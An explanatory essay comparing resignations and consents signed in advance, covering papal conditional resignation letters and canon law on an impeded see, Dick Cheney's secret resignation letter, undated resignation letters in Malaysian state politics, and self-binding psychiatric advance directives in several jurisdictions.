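John Paul II adopted Paul VI's scheme on February 15, 1989. He kept the same triggers, resigned to the same official, and named nearly the same group to help the dean decide. As a precaution, he added that if the heads of the Curia could not meet in the normal way, the dean was to act with the cardinals who led the three ranks of the college.

John Paul II wrote a second text in 1994, as he approached 75, the age at which canon law asks other bishops to offer their resignations. He wrote that when surgeons removed an intestinal tumor two years earlier, he had wondered whether God meant to settle the problem himself before any incapacity set in. The tumor was benign. According to Catholic News Service's *Papal letters of resignation in case of impairment* (2022), he then confirmed that he had put his conditional resignation in writing, and added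 that in any other circumstances he felt a serious obligation of conscience to carry on.

A resignation written years before it is needed is open to the objection that the writer has since changed his mind. John Paul's second text reached the same conclusion five years after the first, which made that objection harder to sustain, at least for a while, though he may not have intended this.

John Paul's last years came closest to testing any of the published letters. He had Parkinson's disease, and toward the end he could neither walk nor speak clearly. Biographers say he worked only a few hours a day and left all but the essential decisions to a handful of aides, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tough question for cardinals* (2005). Someone could reasonably have argued that he was no longer "sufficiently" exercising his office, but he could still make his wishes known, and he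 wanted to stay. If the dean had activated the letter, he would have been overruling the pope, and few cardinals would have followed him.

Few people could have raised the matter anyway. Joseph Ratzinger, who as dean would have had to lead the decision, learned of the letter in 2003. In 2005 Cardinal Jorge Mejía, a longtime associate of the pope, said it would be "desirable and prudent" for John Paul to have drafted a resignation in case he became incapacitated, which John Paul had done 16 years earlier. John Paul died in office that April. Sławomir Oder, the priest in charge of his sainthood cause, published both texts in 2010.

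### The letters of Benedict XVI and Francis

Ratzinger succeeded John Paul as Benedict XVI and soon signed a similar declaration. His secretary, Georg Gänswein, later described its origin in a memoir that Ganarin quotes. A doctor who was an old friend had written to Benedict about his health and the risk of another blood clot, and suggested it would be responsible to leave some instructions. Benedict drafted the text himself and asked Cardinal Julián Herranz, a former head of the Vatican's office for legislative texts, to check its substance and legal form. Herranz kept a copy, which he returned in 2013.

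In an interview published in December 2022, the Spanish newspaper *ABC* asked Pope Francis whether the Church needed a rule for a pope suddenly incapacitated by illness or an accident. He replied that in practice there already was one, because he had signed his resignation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pope Francis reveals he has a resignation note prepared*. In 2013 he had given it to Cardinal Tarcisio Bertone, then secretary of state, to be used if he had an "impediment for medical reasons or whatever". Bertone left that post the same year, and Francis assumed that he had passed the letter on to his successor, Pietro Parolin.

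A few months later, Francis told Jesuits in Congo that he had written the letter two months after his election, and added, "I don't know where this letter is." According to a February 2025 report in America, he described the trigger more narrowly this time, as a health problem that prevented him from exercising his ministry and left him without the full consciousness he would need to resign. That would exclude a pope in John Paul's condition, who could have resigned and chose not to. Francis had not published the letter when he revealed that it existed, so nobody outside a small circle could say who was supposed to accept it.

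A pope who doesn't know where his resignation letter is can't easily withdraw it or be confident that anyone will deliver it. At least two named officials knew about Paul's letter. Francis relied on one man to keep his, as Dick Cheney had done, and then to remember it when changing jobs.

### What canon law requires

Under canon 332 §2 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* (1983), a pope's resignation is valid if he makes it freely and manifests it properly. Nobody has to accept it, and he presents it to no one (Library of Congress, 2013). Gianfranco Ghirlanda, the canon lawyer who wrote the article in *La Civiltà Cattolica*, thought a pope could manifest his resignation properly by resigning publicly, in writing or aloud, before at least two witnesses.

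Other canons govern resignations from church offices in general. A person must be of sound mind to resign. A resignation is void if it results from grave fear, deceit, a substantial error or a corrupt bargain. The person can withdraw a resignation until it takes effect.

The letters of Paul VI and John Paul II fit these rules awkwardly. Both popes asked the dean to accept a resignation that, under the present code, needs no acceptance. The most sensible reading is that they were appointing him to decide whether the resignation should take effect. A pope can probably do that, since he is also the Church's supreme lawmaker. Ganarin concedes this but argues that a letter kept secret fails the requirement that a resignation be properly manifested, which exists so that the Church will know its pope has resigned.

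These letters involve both the law on resignation and the law on the impeded see, a diocese whose bishop is alive but unable to govern it. Under canon 412, an ordinary diocese is impeded when captivity, banishment, exile or incapacity keeps the bishop from communicating with his people, even by letter. A substitute then runs the diocese. If the bishop will never recover, the pope can remove him and appoint another, so ordinary bishops do not need to write secret resignations.

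Rome is a diocese too, but the last step is missing there. An old principle, now canon 1404, holds that nobody judges the first see. Under canon 335, when the Roman see is vacant or "entirely impeded", nobody may alter anything in the government of the whole Church, and everyone must follow the special laws for that situation. John Paul II issued a detailed law for a vacancy in 1996, but no pope had issued one for an impeded see by 2023, when Ganarin was writing.

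The letters and the code also set different conditions. Canon 335 applies when the pope is *entirely* unable to govern, while Paul and John Paul said they would resign if they could not govern *sufficiently*. A pope with moderate dementia, or one who is alert for an hour each morning, could be unable to govern sufficiently without being entirely unable, and the dean would then have to decide under the letters how much governing is enough.

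### Benedict XVI resigns in person

A pope can satisfy the law much more easily when he is well enough to act, as Benedict was when he resigned. On February 11, 2013, he told a gathering of cardinals, in Latin, that he was renouncing his office "with full freedom" and that the see would become vacant at 8 p.m. on February 28. He was the first pope to resign in almost 600 years, and he did not use his earlier letter. He later said that his predecessors had written their letters mainly with dementia in mind, and that toward the end of his papacy he had realized that a pope's capacities can fail in other ways.

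Benedict himself judged that his strength was no longer adequate, and nobody had to verify this or could have contradicted him. A conditional letter is useful only to a pope who can't resign this way.

Some Catholics disputed Benedict's resignation, arguing that he had given up the exercise of the papacy but kept the office itself, which would have made Francis an impostor. Benedict rejected this in an August 2014 letter to the priest Nicola Bux, calling the speculation absurd and contrary to clear doctrine, as reported in L'Unione Sarda's *Pope Ratzinger's unpublished letter*. Bux published the letter in 2025 to close the debate over who had been the real pope, according to Omnes (2025). Benedict was able to answer the doubters himself, which a pope in a coma could not do.

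### A pope in a lasting coma

Suppose a pope signs a resignation at 68, using Paul VI's wording. Twelve years later he has a stroke and falls into a coma, and after three months his doctors see no change.

Someone first has to produce the letter, but no law obliges its holder to do so or even to admit that it exists. The aides running the Vatican day to day may hope the pope will recover, or may want to keep their positions. Ganarin raises the possibility that they could make it look as if the pope were still governing throughout a long final illness. He also points out that nobody can check a secret letter against a public original, so it would be hard to disprove a rumor that someone had altered or forged it.

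The dean would then have to establish that the pope's condition met the letter's terms. Neither Paul nor John Paul asked for a medical examination, so the dean could consult a panel of neurologists, the pope's own physician, or nobody. It would be relatively easy to show that a pope in a coma was not governing. But the letter also requires an illness that is presumably incurable or long, and doctors find it hard to predict who will regain consciousness.

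The hardest question is whether the resignation is still the pope's free act. One answer is that he only has to be free when he signs. He was lucid and under no pressure at 68, he foresaw this situation, and he has never said anything different since. People ordinarily treat a will the same way. Ganarin disagrees. In his view, a resignation expresses a present intention to leave, so the pope must be able to form that intention on the day it takes effect. The pope also has the right to cancel his resignation until then. He cannot do so in a coma, so his silence is no evidence that he still agrees.

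The pope might also have cancelled his resignation letter without leaving any record. Ganarin imagines a sick pope who tells his closest collaborators that he has changed his mind but never puts it in writing. Some of them might carry out the written resignation, while others insist that he had withdrawn it.

A resignation letter signed in advance seems valid for a coma, because the pope has no later wish for it to override. But after the dean announced the resignation and the cardinals elected a successor, a minority of bishops could still conclude that the letter was invalid. They would hold that the see was never vacant, because the man in the hospital was still pope, and that the election was therefore void. Canon lawyers have a maxim that a doubtful pope counts as no pope. It is meant to protect the Church from uncertain elections, but here it would help the dissenters, who would only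 need to establish a serious doubt. That doubt would extend to the bishops and cardinals the new pope appointed, and to the next pope those cardinals elected.

The cardinals could try to act without the letter. In his 2013 article, Ghirlanda listed certain and permanent insanity, or total mental infirmity, as one of four ways a papacy ends, alongside death, resignation, and notorious heresy, apostasy or schism. The cardinals would declare the fact after expert medical reports, and in his view this would not amount to deposing the pope. But Geraldina Boni, a professor of canon law at the University of Bologna, said in Appia Institute's *On the Papacy* (2025) that the cardinals do not have this power now and would need a papal law to give it to them. Without such a law, anything they did could look like removing the pope.

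The Church could instead wait. The Curia would handle routine business, but nobody would do what only a pope can do, such as canonize saints or issue an infallible teaching. No pope has so far delegated the power to appoint bishops, either. These limits are tolerable for the few weeks between a pope's death and the next election, but with modern medicine a coma can last for years.

### The canonists' draft law

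In July 2021, Boni (2021), in *Una proposta di legge, frutto della collaborazione della scienza canonistica*, called for the missing law and outlined what it might contain, drawing heavily on the work of the Spanish canonist Antonio Viana. She worked with an international group of canon lawyers who posted their drafts online and invited other scholars to improve them. Glatz (2021), in *Where Peter is*, reported that the group planned to give the result to the pope, who could use it or not.

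The proposal distinguishes between a pope who will probably recover and one who will not. During a temporary incapacity, the College of Cardinals would govern, with a group of seven handling ordinary affairs. The cardinals would end the arrangement once doctors found that the pope had recovered. Boni suggested a new medical report every three or six months. She also thought that if the incapacity lasted a long time, those governing in the pope's place should be able to do some things that canon 335 now seems to rule out, such as appointing bishops to dioceses that had gone too long without one.

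For a permanent incapacity, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The pope's own doctors reach a clear finding. The camerlengo, the cardinal who looks after the Holy See's property between popes, then starts the process in agreement with the dean.
2. The secretary of state picks five doctors from a standing list of 15 specialists from different countries.
3. The five report on whether the incapacity is total, certain and incurable. If they are unsure, they wait several months and examine the pope again, and the rules for a temporary incapacity apply in the meantime.
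4. The dean convenes the cardinals, who vote on the report. Boni proposed a two-thirds majority, and preferred to include cardinals over 80, who cannot vote in a papal election.
5. If the vote passes, the see becomes vacant and the cardinals prepare to elect a new pope.

This rule answers most of the practical objections to the letters. Everybody would know it in advance, so any bishop could urge the camerlengo and the dean to begin. The medical evidence would be independent, and there would be no single sheet of paper to lose or forge. The whole college would vote, instead of mainly department heads whose jobs depended on the outcome. The secretary of state is a weak point, since he would choose the five doctors and would lose his post if they found the pope incurable, but he could choose only from an existing list.

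The theological difficulty is to explain how this differs from removing the pope. Boni argues that the cardinals would only certify a fact, and the papacy would then end automatically under a law that a pope had issued, much as it ends at death. Medieval canonists had already suggested that insanity is equivalent to death. In practice the cardinals' vote would still settle whether a living man remained pope, so the argument depends heavily on the distinction between certifying a fact and removing him. The pope's own consent supports that distinction, because any pope could repeal the law while he was well, and one who left it standing would have accepted that it applied to him.

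Another canonist, Eduardo Baura, objected that a new way for a papacy to end would affect the essence of the office as Christ established it. He preferred that each pope write his own resignation with the draft's safeguards built in, or at least expressly confirm the law. Viana replied that incapacity prevents a pope from resigning, so the Church needs a different way to deal with it. Baura's version would leave no doubt that the incapacitated pope had agreed, but it would also bring back the question of whether an old signature still counts.

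The drafters allowed for both approaches. Under their text, the camerlengo must first check whether the pope has left valid written instructions, which would prevail over the standard procedure. Ganarin suggests deleting this exception because it weakens the law. His objection has merit, since a pope could still leave a secret letter of the old kind, which would override the drafters' safeguards.

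The draft has two gaps. Boni thought a pope was so unlikely to recover after doctors had found him incurable that the law need not provide for it, but such a recovery would produce a former pope who had never chosen to resign. The second gap is that the procedure for ending a papacy covers only total incapacity. Boni has said that the group was thinking of John Paul II's final months, but he could still express his wishes for most of that time, and the draft leaves a pope in that condition to decide by his own conscience whether to stay.

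At first, senior church authorities did not want to be involved in the proposal, some critics accused the group of audacity, and Boni resigned from the board of the international association of canon lawyers because of the opposition. But after Francis revealed his letter in 2022, Ghirlanda called for a clear law under which the cardinals would declare, on medical advice, that a pope was irreversibly incapacitated. Boni noted in 2025 that Ghirlanda, one of the advisers Francis listened to most, had since proposed solutions very similar to her group's.

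### Francis's last illness

Francis went into the hospital in February 2025 with a serious lung infection, and people soon asked whether he would resign or whether somebody would use his letter. He had said the letter was for a pope who was not fully conscious. The Vatican reported that he was meeting senior aides and doing some work from the hospital, so the condition had not been met. In mid-March, while he was still in the hospital, Boni said she did not know whether he would issue the missing law or had already done so.

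Francis returned to the Vatican later that month and died on April 21, after a stroke and a coma that lasted a few hours at most. His death left the see vacant in the ordinary way, so no dean had to judge whether an illness was incurable, and nobody had to locate the resignation letter he had given to Bertone. If he had survived the stroke without waking, the cardinals would have faced nearly every question the canonists had raised, and most of them had never seen the letter.

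On May 8 the cardinals elected Leo XIV, who has a doctorate in canon law. He now has to decide whether to write the law that canon 335 refers to, and whether to sign a resignation letter of his own in the meantime.

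## Signed resignations held by someone else: Dick Cheney and the Perak assembly

Dick Cheney, George W. Bush's vice president, signed his resignation on March 28, 2001, 67 days after taking office. He had already had several heart attacks, and he worried that another one, or a stroke, would leave him alive but unable to do the job. In an NBC interview a decade later, quoted in IOL's *Cheney heads will explode in Washington*, he said there was "no mechanism for getting rid of a vice-president who can't function".

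Cheney was right that the law provides no way to remove an incapacitated vice president. Congress can impeach and remove a vice president for serious misconduct, but a stroke is not misconduct, and the 25th Amendment's inability procedures apply only to presidents. If Bush had died while Cheney was in a coma, Cheney would have become president, with no vice president to start the process of declaring him unable to serve. If Cheney resigned while Bush was still in office, Bush could nominate a new vice president for Congress to confirm.

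### Cheney's instruction to his lawyer

Cheney read from the letter on *60 Minutes* in 2013. After citing section 20 of title 3 of the United States Code, he had written "I, Richard B. Cheney, hereby resign the office of vice president", according to the transcript in Grabien's *Dick Cheney Opens Up About Nearly Resigning in 2001*. He stated the condition in an instruction to his counsel, David Addington, rather than in that sentence. Blackman's *Dick Cheney developed workaround for 25th Amendment* (2013) recounts that Addington was to deliver the letter to Bush if Cheney became incapacitated. The letter stayed in a safe, and only Bush and one member of Cheney's staff knew about it, according to Fox News' *Cheney had a secret resignation letter while No. 2*. In Time's *Cheney Wrote Resignation Letter Because of Heart Problems*, Cheney said Bush was a little surprised but thought the letter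 was a good idea.

The law Cheney cited makes an unconditional letter attractive. Under the United States Code's *Resignation or refusal of office* (2000), the only evidence of a vice president's resignation is a signed document delivered to the office of the secretary of state. If Cheney had written "if I become incapacitated" into the letter, someone would have had to establish that he was incapacitated before anyone could rely on it. Without those words, officials needed only a signed and delivered letter. But the sentence he read out would not have stopped someone from delivering the letter while he was well.

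Two people would have had to act before the letter took effect. Addington would have had to conclude that Cheney was incapacitated and take the letter to Bush. In practice, Bush would then have made the final decision, because the law requires a resignation to be delivered to the secretary of state's office. He would have had good reason to wait for the doctors, since a vice president who resigns has no right to return even if he recovers, unlike a president who transfers power under Section 3.

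This arrangement also protected Cheney from Bush. A president cannot dismiss a vice president, but Bush effectively could have if he had held a signed, unconditional resignation. Cheney left the letter with his own lawyer, Addington, so that Bush could not use it without Addington's help. But either Bush or Addington could defeat the plan by doing nothing, and Addington had some reason to delay because his job depended on Cheney's.

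While he was well, Cheney could have ended the arrangement by asking for the letter back. Nobody ever delivered it, and he served out both terms.

### Undated letters in Malaysian politics

Malaysian political parties have used the same device against their own legislators. The law professor Shad Faruqi describes the practice in the Malaysian Bar's *By-elections and the Constitution*. A party made its candidates sign undated resignation letters before letting them run. If one later changed sides or fell out with the party, the leader could fill in a date and send the letter to the speaker of the legislature.

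Like Cheney's, these letters were unconditional as written, and the condition was understood separately. But Cheney had chosen a holder who worked for him, while the Malaysian legislators had to leave their letters with the organization they might one day want to defy.

After his party sent his undated resignation letter to parliament, Sinyium anak Mutit, a member from Sarawak, sued the party's chairman, Ong Kee Hui, for the allowances he had lost. In September 1981 the High Court in Kuching awarded him more than $41,000 in Malaysian currency, according to opposition leader Lim Kit Siang's 1984 statement, *DAP calls on Election Commission to reject the so-called 'resignation' letter*. The judge held that a contract requiring a member to resign on leaving the party was against public policy, because enforcing it would degrade the legislature. The Federal Court also held the arrangement illegal,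 in a decision that lawyers date to 1982 or 1983.

The ruling did not end the practice. Joseph Pairin Kitingan, a member of the Sabah state assembly, had given an undated resignation letter to the chief minister, Harris Salleh. On August 16, 1984, he gave the assembly's assistant clerk a second letter cancelling the first. Later that month the speaker announced that he had received Pairin's resignation anyway. Pairin told Lim that he had not resigned voluntarily. Despite the court ruling and his written cancellation, Pairin had to defend his seat in a by-election that December, which he won by 3,685 votes to 637, according to Lim (1984). In *Tan Sri Sunoh Marso should be removed as Sabah State Assembly Speaker*, Lim (1985) accused the same speaker of forwarding three more letters after their signers had revoked them. Lim was a partisan witness, but the by-election is a matter of record.

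### Perak, February 2009

The best-known dispute over such letters took place in the state of Perak, which the Pakatan Rakyat alliance had governed since the March 2008 election. On February 1, 2009, the assembly's speaker, V. Sivakumar, announced that two members, Jamaluddin Mohd Radzi and Mohd Osman Mohd Jailu, had resigned. The next day he notified the Election Commission that their seats were vacant. Both men denied resigning. They said Sivakumar had the undated letters they had signed after the election, according to The Nut Graph's *Perak speaker informs EC two vacant state seats* (2009).

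The commission met for almost two hours on February 3 to consider a letter from the speaker reporting the resignations and another from the two members disowning them. Its chairman, Abdul Aziz Mohd Yusof, said afterwards that there were doubts about the resignation letters and that both members had confirmed they had not authorized them. The commission therefore would not hold by-elections. The Nut Graph's *EC* (2009) reports that he also said it was not the commission's task to investigate, and that anyone who disagreed could go to court.

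Sivakumar received a third letter the same day, in the name of Hee Yit Foong, according to *Perak Speaker files suit against EC, three assemblymen*, a news story reposted by rajahram (2009). He declared all three seats vacant, but the commission refused to fill any of them. The three members stayed in the assembly as independents friendly to the rival coalition, Barisan Nasional, which took over the state government.

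Under Perak's constitution, anyone who resigns from the assembly cannot sit in it again for five years. If their letters had counted as resignations, the three Perak members could not have asked voters to return them in a by-election, as Pairin could.

In March Sivakumar sued the Election Commission and the three members, and the members asked the Federal Court who had the final say over a vacancy. On April 9 five judges ruled unanimously for the members. *Only EC can determine vacancy* (Yatim, 2009) reports the court's written reasons, released in June. A Perak assemblyman can resign by writing to the speaker, but a by-election follows only once the commission has established that there is a vacancy. The speaker's job was therefore to receive the letter and pass it on, and his declaration that the seats were vacant was void. Justice Nik Hashim, who wrote the judgment, noted that the position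 was different in India and Singapore, where a resignation letter can itself vacate the seat.

The judgment also gave the commission a larger role than its chairman had wanted. The commission could enquire into "any matter relating to the purported resignation", according to the extract in LoyarBurok's *Full FCt grounds of judgment by Nik Hashim FCJ* (2009). It had enquired no further after seeing that the members objected.

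N.H. Chan, a retired Court of Appeal judge, attacked the ruling in *The regurgitation of not administering justice according to law* (LoyarBurok, 2009). Perak's constitution gives the assembly the final decision on whether a member has become disqualified. Chan argued that because resigning disqualifies a member for five years, the commission could not establish a vacancy until the assembly had voted on whether the three had resigned. The constitution's text gives his argument some support, but such a vote would have been awkward. The three seats decided which side controlled the assembly, so members would have been voting on who governed the state.

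After the ruling, the High Court gave Sivakumar, by then ousted as speaker, permission to challenge the commission's refusal, according to Malaysiakini's *Sivakumar gets leave to challenge EC's decision*. In September 2009 the lawyer S. Ambiga argued that the commission had acted beyond its powers, as reported in The Nut Graph's *EC acted beyond powers, court told* (2009). The three members had meanwhile kept their seats and the government had changed, so it was Sivakumar's side that had to sue.

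### Whether an old signature is still consent

The Federal Court ruled on who could declare a vacancy, so it did not need to decide whether someone who signs a resignation in March and objects the following February has resigned.

The lawyer Tommy Thomas thought the members were responsible for what they had signed. He told Loh (2009), in *Hard for PKR duo to contest resignations*, that legally they had consented in advance. The next day Thomas (2009), in *By-election not required if crossovers occur*, compared an undated resignation to a signed blank cheque. He argued that if you give someone a blank cheque and they withdraw more than you intended, you cannot complain, because you gave them the means. Businesses routinely rely on documents signed in advance, and Thomas saw no reason to treat politicians differently. He also thought the courts could set the Sinyium ruling aside in Perak's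 case, because the politicians in Sinyium's party had also agreed to donate their parliamentary pay to the party, and this had distracted the judges from the letters.

The comparison with a cheque also supports the other side, because someone who regrets writing a cheque can tell the bank to stop payment before it clears. Pairin did the equivalent ten days before the speaker's announcement, and it made no difference. The Perak members are a harder case because they seem to have objected only after Sivakumar announced their resignations. But a resignation, unlike a cheque drawn on the signer's own money, also deprives a constituency of the representative it elected.

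When a similar case arose in Sabah in 2021, another lawyer, New Sin Yew, told Julia Chan of the Malay Mail that the speaker had to ask whether the member wanted to resign on the date somebody sent the letter. If not, he said, the member had not resigned, and the letter was only an unenforceable contract. Canon lawyers disagree over the same question of intent in the case of a pope in a coma.

The member in that case, Hassan Gani Amir, had signed a resignation letter and recorded a video pledging loyalty to his party, Warisan, before the 2020 election. The party could use the letter if he left or was expelled, among other reasons, so it could trigger his resignation itself by expelling him. When Hassan moved to the governing coalition in February 2021, Warisan sent the letter to the speaker, who called it ineffective, according to The Vibes' *Court rejects Warisan's bid to force Sebatik rep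 to vacate seat* (2022). Hassan said the party would not have let him run without signing. One lawyer replied that this was not duress, since nobody had threatened Hassan with violence and he knew what he was signing.

In June 2022 Justice Wong Siong Tung of the High Court held that the letter and the pledge together made up an unlawful scheme, because a legislator must be free to use independent judgment, as reported in The Star's *Warisan fails in legal bid to remove Hassan from Sebatik seat* (2022). He said the proper penalty for a broken political promise was losing votes at the next election. The decision did not rest on duress, so its reasoning applies even to a member who signed willingly.

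### When the signer can object

Suppose a severe stroke leaves Cheney unconscious. Addington gives the letter to Bush, who waits a month and then sends it to the secretary of state. Cheney has expressed no later wish that conflicts with the letter, and hardly anyone would have a reason to challenge it.

Now suppose the stroke leaves Cheney able to talk but badly impaired. Bush sends the letter, and Cheney announces that he is fine and has not resigned. Officials then have two statements from the same man, as the Election Commission did in Perak, and in the later one he says he wants to stay. They could follow the earlier one only if they found him no longer competent to change his mind. Cheney had used a private letter because the Constitution gave nobody the job of making that finding about a vice president. He could argue that he had withdrawn the resignation, or that Addington had broken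 his instructions by treating him as incapacitated. Nobody could use the sentence he read out to prove him wrong, because it did not define incapacity.

The letter therefore works best when the signer is too ill to dispute it, and worst when the signer is healthy and accused of misconduct or disloyalty. A legislature can change this by law, as Delaware has done by letting company directors make their resignations irrevocable. Without such a law, a letter used against an unwilling signer may still work for a while if the official who receives it sides with the holder. Courts had already condemned such letters when the Sabah speaker acted on Pairin's in 1984, even though Pairin had revoked it. In 2021 a different speaker dismissed Hassan's letter, in an assembly that Hassan's new allies controlled.

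The holder's discretion is dangerous even when the arrangement begins with a decent purpose. Perak's voters had a fair complaint, since they elected one government and got another ten months later without voting again. But a party leader can use the same undated letter against a member who defects for money, one who votes against a bad budget, or one the leader dislikes. If the two sides never wrote down when the letter could be used, the signer has very little to show a court, particularly if the holder remembers the agreement differently.

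Malaysia has since dealt with defectors by law. State governments had earlier tried to legislate against defection, but in 1992 the Supreme Court held that losing a seat for changing parties infringed freedom of association. A constitutional amendment in 2022 overcame that ruling for the federal parliament. After a complaint, the speaker of the lower house can now establish that a defector's seat is vacant, and the defector may run in the by-election, according to Fulcrum's *Loopholes in Malaysia's Anti-Defection Law*. The process doesn't require a signed resignation letter or an inquiry into whether the member still wanted to resign when it arrived.

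The speaker still has to judge whether the member has defected. In January 2026 the Federal Court refused, with one judge dissenting, to reopen one such decision that the party Bersatu had challenged. The court said the speaker "is not a rubber stamp", The Star reported in *Court upholds Speaker's decision* (2026). A party can no longer write its own terms for removing a member and keep them private, and it has to persuade the speaker that the member has defected.

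## Ulysses contracts and psychiatric advance directives

Malaysian judges sided with legislators who objected to resignations they had signed earlier. By contrast, some psychiatric patients want their doctors to follow an advance directive even though they expect to object to it when the time comes.

Many of these patients have bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and usually depression, often with long healthy periods in between. In mania, people typically have relentless energy, sleep little, and lose their inhibitions and doubts. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician in England who had been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he let strangers into his flat, and they took everything, including the bed. When he was well, P could list the early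 signs: he talked fast, became irritable and grandiose, preached the Bible and went traveling. Doctors usually found him too well to detain at that stage. He hated being detained, but letting an episode develop was worse, so for three years he had been asking them to admit him by force as soon as one began, even if he still seemed to have some control.

### Ordinary directives and self-binding directives

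A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which people state, while they have the capacity to decide, which treatments they would want or refuse in a later mental health crisis. Directives began as a protection against unwanted treatment, and many still serve that purpose. A patient might refuse a drug that once made them ill, ask for a particular hospital, or appoint a relative to make decisions.

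None of this would help P, who wanted doctors to overrule him. He needed a self-binding directive, which adds a clause asking for treatment or admission even if the writer later objects. Psychiatrists and lawyers also call it a Ulysses contract.

When lawyers call a directive binding, they may mean that it binds the doctors or the patient. *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy*, by Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, compares the law in 11 jurisdictions. In Germany, a valid directive binds the doctors, who cannot give a drug that the patient refused in it, even if a court has committed the patient as a danger to others. The Netherlands and Washington State have laws meant to hold patients to their own earlier consent. In the Australian state of Victoria, a psychiatric directive only guides the doctors.

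Most of these systems depend on decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Capacity is specific to each decision, so a person may be able to choose a lawyer but not a treatment. Mania makes capacity harder to assess because patients can lose it without losing their ability to argue. According to Gergel and Owen, manic patients tend to lose awareness that they are ill, and so can't apply to themselves what they understand in the abstract. A patient might explain accurately what lithium does for people with bipolar disorder but insist that she no longer has it.

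Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. Patients often regain that capacity in about a month.

### An invented patient in Washington State

Nora is a 41-year-old architect in Seattle who has had three manic episodes. In March, when she is well, she fills in the form in the Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023). She must choose whether the directive takes effect immediately, if she becomes incapacitated, or when symptoms she describes appear. She chooses the last option and lists three nights with less than four hours' sleep, spending more than $2,000 in a day, and calling former clients after midnight. She consents to up to 14 days in a psychiatric hospital, the legal maximum, and appoints her brother as her agent to make decisions for her.

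Nora also has to state whether she wants to be able to revoke the directive while she is incapacitated, and she says no. She can still cancel it in writing at any time while she has capacity.

Two adults who know Nora watch her sign, and declare that she does not appear incapacitated or under pressure. The witnesses cannot be her brother or other relatives, the doctors treating her, or anyone who would profit from her treatment. No doctor has to examine her, because the law presumes that adults have capacity. The law also forbids clinics and insurers to require a signed directive in exchange for care or coverage. This rule addresses one of Schelling's worries about self-binding contracts, that powerful people would start demanding them.

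In October, Nora's brother notices all three signs and calls her clinic. The directive is now in effect, but the hospital cannot admit her over her objection until two professionals find that she lacks capacity. At least one must have examined her in person, and at least one must have psychiatric or psychological training. The clinic must tell Nora about the assessment and let her know that she can ask a court to decide instead. If nobody reaches a decision within 48 hours, the law treats her as having capacity.

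The professionals may well find that Nora still has capacity. She wanted help in the first week of an episode, when she may still fully understand what the hospital is offering. In that case, her list of signs would have brought two professionals to see her early, but they could only try to persuade her.

Suppose instead that they find she lacks capacity, and Nora still refuses to go in. The hospital can admit her under the directive only after these steps:

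1. A doctor, physician assistant or psychiatric nurse practitioner on its staff evaluates her condition and history, and determines with a second professional that she is incapacitated.
2. Her brother gives informed consent as her agent.
3. The clinician states in writing that she needs inpatient evaluation or treatment, and that a less restrictive setting would not be enough.
4. The clinician records the findings in her medical record.

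As soon as she is admitted, Nora can ask a court to release her. Staff must reassess her capacity within five days, or sooner if she seems to have regained it. If she has regained capacity, she can leave unless the hospital detains her under the state's ordinary commitment law.

Nora can also leave without recovering. Under a clause in the section on admission, the hospital must discharge patients who ask to leave and also *act* as if they want to leave, and nobody may restrain them to prevent it. Nora cannot revoke her directive, but she could probably prevent it from keeping her there by asking to leave and walking to the door. To keep her, the hospital would have to start civil commitment, which it could have done even if she had never written a directive.

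*The Choice to Limit Choice*, a law review note, recommended Washington's statute as a model for other states, partly because it lets patients make their directives irrevocable. But patients still have the right to walk out, so the hospital has very little power to keep one who is determined to leave. Nora's directive would be most useful if she objected to being admitted but then stayed.

### The Netherlands

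The Netherlands has recognized self-binding directives since 2008 and replaced the original rules in 2020. An independent expert must certify that the person has capacity when writing the directive, and a clinician must approve it. The directive must state the circumstances in which it applies, how long it remains valid, the treatment the person wants, how long doctors may treat them by force, and whom to contact. The person can cancel it only in writing.

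Dutch law normally allows compulsory care only if it is proportionate, effective and the only way to remove a risk of serious harm (Dwang in de zorg, *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?*). A self-binding directive is meant to let doctors act sooner. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven patients with directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One psychiatrist described a patient whose directive set criteria that he would meet before reaching the ordinary threshold for compulsory care, so the psychiatrist did not have to wait for that threshold.

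But a judge still has to authorize the treatment, and the procedure is slow. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which authorization should have taken three days at most but took longer, even though everyone, including the court, agreed that the patient needed treatment at once. Since a patient can go from slightly elated to severely ill within days, doctors may instead use the ordinary emergency procedure, in which a mayor orders the care. Members of the research team have proposed a faster procedure in which the psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts could apply jointly, and a judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

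The patients also worried about who would recognize the early signs. One had written that "a bit of excitement" was acceptable, then found it hard to judge how much was too much. Another patient's sister phoned the care team to say that things were going badly. The team replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

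The Netherlands has perhaps the strongest law on self-binding, but very few Dutch patients have completed directives, and doctors rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. The country has therefore produced little evidence of how well self-binding works.

### England and Wales after the Mental Health Act 2025

English law has no self-binding directive. Nora could ask in writing for early admission, but two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, would have to agree that the ordinary grounds for detaining her existed. They could consider her request but would not be bound by it.

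The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which became law on December 18, 2025, will give such requests a formal place. Its section on *Help and information for patients* defines an advance choice document as a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about future admission or treatment, for use if they lack capacity at the time. Health bodies will have to make information about these documents available and give help with writing one to people they consider suitable. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026), a parliamentary committee had wanted patients to have a statutory right to a document, but the Act does not create that right.

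Clinicians deciding on treatment will have to consider what an incapacitated patient wrote earlier, and the Act gives particular weight to refusals. Suppose Nora has made a valid advance decision to refuse one antipsychotic drug. If doctors detain her and she lacks capacity, they can normally give her that drug only if there is a "compelling reason" and an independent doctor certifies the treatment. There is a compelling reason, for example, if no other suitable treatment exists or if she has also refused all the alternatives. Doctors can therefore overrule a patient who refuses every treatment more easily than one who refuses a single drug.

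The Act does less for someone who wants early admission. It will allow detention only if serious harm may otherwise come to the health or safety of the patient or someone else, but Nora mainly fears losing her savings and her clients. She could describe in her document how earlier episodes turned dangerous, which might persuade the assessors. The document would not lower the threshold, though, and P already had trouble meeting the old one.

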